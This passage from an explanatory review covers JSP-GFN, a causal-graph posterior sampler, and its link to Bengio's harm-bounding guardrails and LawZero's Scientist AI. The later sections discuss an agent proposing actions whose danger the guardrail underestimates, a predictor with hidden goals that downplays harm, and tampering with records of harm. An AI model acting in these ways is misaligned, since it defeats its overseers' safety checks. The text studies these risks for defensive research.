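MH-MC³ did about 4% better than JSP-GFN on the proteins, but JSP-GFN did better on the genes, where its score was about a quarter of MH-MC³'s (lower is better). Both comparisons give a single number per method, without a margin of error. As in the five-variable test, the paper doesn't report how long the chains ran, so it's hard to tell whether MCMC failed on the genes because of the size of the problem or because it stopped too early.

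The protein scores may also be poor in absolute terms. Each protein has three possible activity levels, so assigning equal probability to every level would score 1,200 × 11 × ln 3, or about 1.45 × 10⁴. If the published figures are totals over the 1,200 test measurements, this uniform guess would beat all three methods.

A good predictive score does not show that the posterior is right. MH-MC³ predicted well on the protein data, but it had almost no correlation with the exact posterior on five variables. In the two-variable example, A → B and B → A predict new observations equally well, so omitting one of them barely affects the score. An experiment that sets A could reveal the omission. If A causes B but the sampler produces only B → A, B will respond to the change in A even though every sampled model predicts that it won't.

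### Why the true graph is a poor yardstick

In simulations, researchers know which graph generated the data, so they can compare the sampled graphs with it. A common measure is the expected structural Hamming distance, the average number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one. Deleu and colleagues report it but give it little weight, because with limited data even the exact posterior should include many graphs other than the true one.

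The two-variable example shows that this measure can reward unjustified confidence. Suppose that the true graph is no arrow, A → B or B → A with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. In this small case every wrong graph is one change away from the true one. A sampler that always returns A → B is wrong with probability 0.55, so its expected distance is 0.55. A correct sampler draws its graph from the same probabilities as the truth, and the expected distance is

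0.10 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.585

The correct sampler scores worse than the one that ignores all uncertainty. The measure also favors graphs with too few arrows. If the true graph has 40 arrows, an empty graph is 40 changes away, while a graph with 40 arrows between the wrong pairs of variables is 80 changes away.

### Limits of the approximation and the model

When neural networks define the relationships between variables, JSP-GFN cannot represent the full posterior over the networks' weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. A network with five hidden units, as in the simulations, therefore has 120 equivalent arrangements of its weights, and one with 16, as in the biological tests, has about 2 × 10¹³. Each arrangement can be a separate mode of the posterior, but JSP-GFN draws the weights from a Normal distribution,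 which has only one mode.

Missing these copies does little harm to predictions, because they all compute the same function. The limitation matters more if quite different functions fit the data about equally well, since JSP-GFN may then represent only one of them for each graph. Deleu and colleagues suggest replacing the Normal distribution with a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one, or with a diffusion model. Drawing the parameters in several steps instead of one could also help.

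The simulations favored the method because Deleu and colleagues fixed the noise variance at the value used to generate the data. Users rarely know this value. If they set it to a quarter of the true variance, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 between two models becomes 4.5⁴, or about 410, and the posterior becomes far too confident. In the non-linear simulations, the fitted networks also had the same architecture as those that generated the data. The gene-expression model instead infers the noise variance.

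Comparing the samples with the exact posterior cannot reveal such errors, because the posterior depends on the model. Nor can it reveal that the real system contains hidden common causes or feedback loops, which JSP-GFN excludes. One remedy Deleu suggests for feedback is to represent each variable separately at successive times. A can then affect B at the next time step, and B can affect A at the one after, without a loop in the graph.

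### Larger networks and newer methods

The largest test of JSP-GFN used 61 genes, while the human genome has roughly 20,000. Nothing in the theory limits the number of variables, but larger graphs need larger neural networks and much better exploration. They are also harder to check, because enumerating all graphs becomes impossible and the estimate of a sample's probability becomes unreliable as the number of arrows grows. Predictive scores can still be computed, but they only rank methods against one another. Deleu describes reliable evaluation at this scale as an open problem.

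The 2023 comparison also predates several competitors. The JSP-GFN experiments did not include *SVI-DAG* (2026), which approximates the posterior by variational inference, or two of its baselines, ProDAG and BayesDAG.

JSP-GFN has to train a new network for each dataset, whereas *DCD-PFN* (2026) trains one network on many simulated datasets so that it can estimate a posterior for a new dataset without retraining. The network first learns to predict each variable's Markov blanket, which narrows the search for the full graph. Its accuracy on real data depends on how closely the simulated systems resemble the real one.

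## Using uncertain causal models to judge whether an action is safe

An AI that relies on only one of the models that fit its data may confidently judge a dangerous action to be safe. This problem is the starting point of Bengio's argument for AI that tracks its uncertainty.

### Bengio's argument

In the May 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, Bengio argued that many causal theories are compatible with any dataset, even an infinite one, unless it includes experiments on every possible cause. Some of those experiments are impossible, such as moving the sun. Only one of the theories is correct, but ordinary training does not encourage a neural network to represent more than one, because the network can fit its data or earn its rewards equally well while relying implicitly on a single theory.

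The essay proposes training one network to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability and a second network to answer questions by averaging over those theories. The AI would reject an action if the averaged probability of major harm exceeded a tiny threshold chosen by people.

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) proposed a stricter rule that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and none of them predicts harm, the action is safe.

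*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers how to judge an action's risk when several theories fit the data and one unknown theory is right. A majority vote among the theories fails if the right one is in the minority. Relying on whichever theory predicts the most harm never underestimates the risk, but it lets the least plausible theory block any action. The paper therefore takes each theory's plausibility into account.

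### Who connects JSP-GFN to AI safety

In the JSP-GFN paper, Deleu and colleagues warn that learning a single graph may lead to "confident but incorrect predictions", but they do not discuss advanced AI. Deleu makes that connection in the introduction to the thesis, arguing that bad models can be dangerous and that their safety becomes critical as AI advances. Deleu cites Bengio there on both the dangers of AI and the risk of committing to one model.

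Bengio's writing also refers to this research. The 2023 essay cites DAG-GFlowNet, which samples graphs without parameters, as an example of a neural network that approximates a posterior over theories. The 2024 essay mentions that such networks can generate causal graphs "on a small scale already". The committee paper (UAI 2025) cites JSP-GFN as evidence that computing the necessary posteriors is feasible.

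### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the true probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true. Their weak bound is

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over theories i of [ P(i | D) × P(harm | i) ] ÷ [ δ × P(true theory) ]

P(i | D) is the posterior probability of theory i, P(harm | i) is the probability that the action causes harm under theory i, and P(true theory) is the true theory's prior probability. The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action and at every moment as data accumulate, so checking more actions does not increase the chance of failure.

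The proof limits how far misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies 1/P(true theory | D) by P(z) / P(z | true theory), where P(z) is the average prediction of all the theories. Since the true theory generates z, the expected value of this factor is

Σ P(z | true theory) × P(z) / P(z | true theory) = Σ P(z) ≤ 1

where the sum covers every z that is possible under the true theory. The inverse posterior therefore does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, implies that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. In that case, the true theory's own term in the formula is at least as large as the true probability of harm, and the maximum over all theories is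 at least as large as that term.

The proof assumes that the theories can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior. It also uses the exact posterior. The observations do not have to be independent.

For independent observations, the paper also shows that, with enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But this requires every theory to predict a different distribution of data, and Markov equivalent graphs can predict the same one. Suppose the prior favors A → B over B → A by two to one, and A → B predicts a 2% probability of harm while B → A predicts 3%. If both graphs fit the data equally well, observations never change the two-to-one ratio, so A → B keeps the higher product and is chosen even if B → A is true.

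### The bound in the two-variable example

In the example with variables A and B, the posterior was 0.10 for no arrow and 0.45 for each direction of the arrow. We fix the weight in each graph, so that each graph counts as one theory, and give each a prior of 1/3. We also assume that an action on A has a 2% chance of causing harm if A → B is true and no chance otherwise.

The average predicted harm is 0.45 × 2%, or 0.9%. With δ = 0.1, the weak bound is

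0.45 × 0.02 ÷ (0.1 × 1/3) = 0.27

or 27%. This is far above 2%, the most that any of the theories predicts, because dividing by δ and the prior multiplies the product by 30.

The paper also proves a stronger bound, which equals the highest harm predicted by any sufficiently plausible theory. Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and one counts as sufficiently plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. α must be smaller than the product of δ and the true theory's prior, which is 1/30 here. With α = 0.03, all three graphs qualify and the bound is 2%.

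| Situation | Posterior of A → B | Average harm | Weak bound | Strong bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.45 | 0.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Many more observations | 0.50 | 1.0% | 30% | 2% |
| An experiment counts against A → B | 0.001 | 0.002% | 0.06% | 0% |
| The sampler misses A → B | 0 (wrong) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the user wants to reject any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, an AI would allow this action if it used the average on the original data or had committed to B → A. It would reject the action if it used either bound. More observations would not show whether the action is safe enough, but an experiment could.

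The last row shows the danger of an inaccurate sampler. If A → B is true, the action does harm with probability 2%, but the average and both bounds are zero. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes the exact posterior. This is why Bengio considers missing modes the most serious kind of error, whereas including an incorrect theory that predicts harm mainly makes the AI too cautious.

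His remedies are to explore more widely during training and to make the AI consider every theory that people have already proposed. The AI could then miss only theories that people had also missed. The second remedy suits JSP-GFN because a user can also score models that experts suggest.

### A test with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the approach on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. This bandit had ten actions, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined their average payoffs. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory with the same prior probability. A payoff above a certain threshold made the bandit explode and ended the game, so seeking high payoffs conflicted with safety. Games lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

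Rejecting actions by their average predicted harm prevented explosions when the permitted risk was small, but not when it was larger. Under the strong bound with α close to 0, there were few explosions, but the agent could take almost no actions and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to those from averaging.

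A 90% guarantee requires α to be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001, so the guardrail would have to be extremely cautious in this game. In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because small risks add up. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each leads to an explosion 93% of the time. To keep the total risk at 1%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.04%.

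### Does JSP-GFN meet the assumptions?

JSP-GFN does not satisfy the bound's assumptions as it stands, because its parameters are continuous. Any single setting of the parameters has a prior probability of zero, so the weak bound divides by zero.

Rounding the parameters restores a positive prior but loosens the weak bound. Suppose the weight in each one-arrow graph can take 100 equally likely values, so that each version of A → B has a prior of 1/300. If the data leave ten versions of A → B equally plausible, each has a posterior of 0.045. The weak bound is then 0.045 × 0.02 ÷ (0.1 × 1/300), or 270%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The strong bound is still 2% if every version predicts the same harm, but Bengio and colleagues note that finding the theories it needs is much harder than approximating the posterior.

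Another option is to count each graph as one theory and average over its parameters. There are finitely many graphs, so each can have a positive prior. However, the guarantee then covers the harm averaged over the parameters that remain plausible for the true graph, and the harm under the actual parameters might be greater.

The number of graphs is also a problem. If all of the roughly 10⁷² DAGs on 20 variables have the same prior, the weak bound with δ = 0.1 multiplies the largest product of posterior and harm by 10⁷³. The strong bound has to include theories whose posteriors are so small that a sampler almost never produces them. Even a theory with a posterior of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

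JSP-GFN also takes its variables as given, and its largest test had 61 variables. An AI that judges actions in the wider world would have to work out which variables matter, including causes that nobody has measured. Harm would have to be one of those variables or be calculable from them.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues list several of the main objections themselves and suggest replies.

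**Tractability.** Computing a posterior over theories may take too much computation. They propose amortized inference, which does most of the computation once, during training. JSP-GFN provides evidence that this works for small systems, but a complete theory of everything an AI has observed would be far larger. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the short stories people imagine about what could go wrong, but they do not derive such a bound.

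The AI must also search for a dangerous theory each time it considers an action. Bengio proposes sampling theories on the assumption that the action causes harm. In JSP-GFN, this would mean multiplying each theory's reward by its predicted harm. In the example, the rewards of 1, 4.5 and 4.5 would become 0, 0.09 and 0, so a correct sampler would always return A → B. The network would need to take the proposed action as an input or be retrained for each action. The JSP-GFN experiments did not test this approach.

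The prior may assign no probability to the true theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. If the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, the posterior never converges. It swings between the two theories infinitely often, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

In the 2024 essay, Bengio replies by allowing every theory that a computer program can express and giving simpler ones a higher prior, such as 2^(−L) for a description of L bits. He argues that this includes the correct theory, or at least the best one that a human could conceive. But the proof works only if the true theory is included. Its prior may also be positive but too small to be useful. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, the weak bound with δ = 0.1 multiplies the product of posterior and harm by about 10³¹.

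People disagree about what counts as harm, and an AI that learns from labeled examples may fit the examples without learning the concept. Bengio proposes treating the meaning of harm as uncertain too. The AI would consider every plausible interpretation of a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in light of human culture as a whole, and avoid actions that are harmful under any of them.

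Harm may also occur without being recorded. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, as two Markov equivalent graphs do. Bengio and colleagues show that, with high probability, a sufficiently small α keeps both theories under consideration until the records first become inaccurate. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the AI can avoid tampering in the first place.

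Some theories that fit the data may predict harm from harmless actions, as the bandit experiment suggests, which could make the AI too cautious. Bengio and colleagues propose having a mentor demonstrate safe behavior, but leave open how much useful activity the AI would still have to give up.

An agent that proposes actions might learn to find ones whose danger the neural network underestimates. Bengio suggests measuring the network's errors and allowing a margin for them. This works for slightly wrong probabilities, but not for theories that the network misses.

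### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI. LawZero intends it to predict events without having preferences about them, and to serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They aim for a system with high intelligence but limited goals and ability to act.

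*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this approach. JSP-GFN infers graphs over measured variables, while the predictor in this paper estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Unlike JSP-GFN, the system can also propose unobserved facts that might explain the data, using a second network.

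The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level when no answer is given. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.9% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the odds are about nine times as high with the answer, and the difference in log-odds is 2.2. Like the rule in the 2023 essay, the predictor estimates an average over explanations rather than the worst plausible case.

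The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous because of hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that these predictors are rare among the possible starting points and that training does not favor them. The proof does not cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as missing A → B because of insufficient training.

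Scientist AI is still under development. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but not a complete algorithm for it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the proof rests on assumptions that experiments have not yet tested. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.
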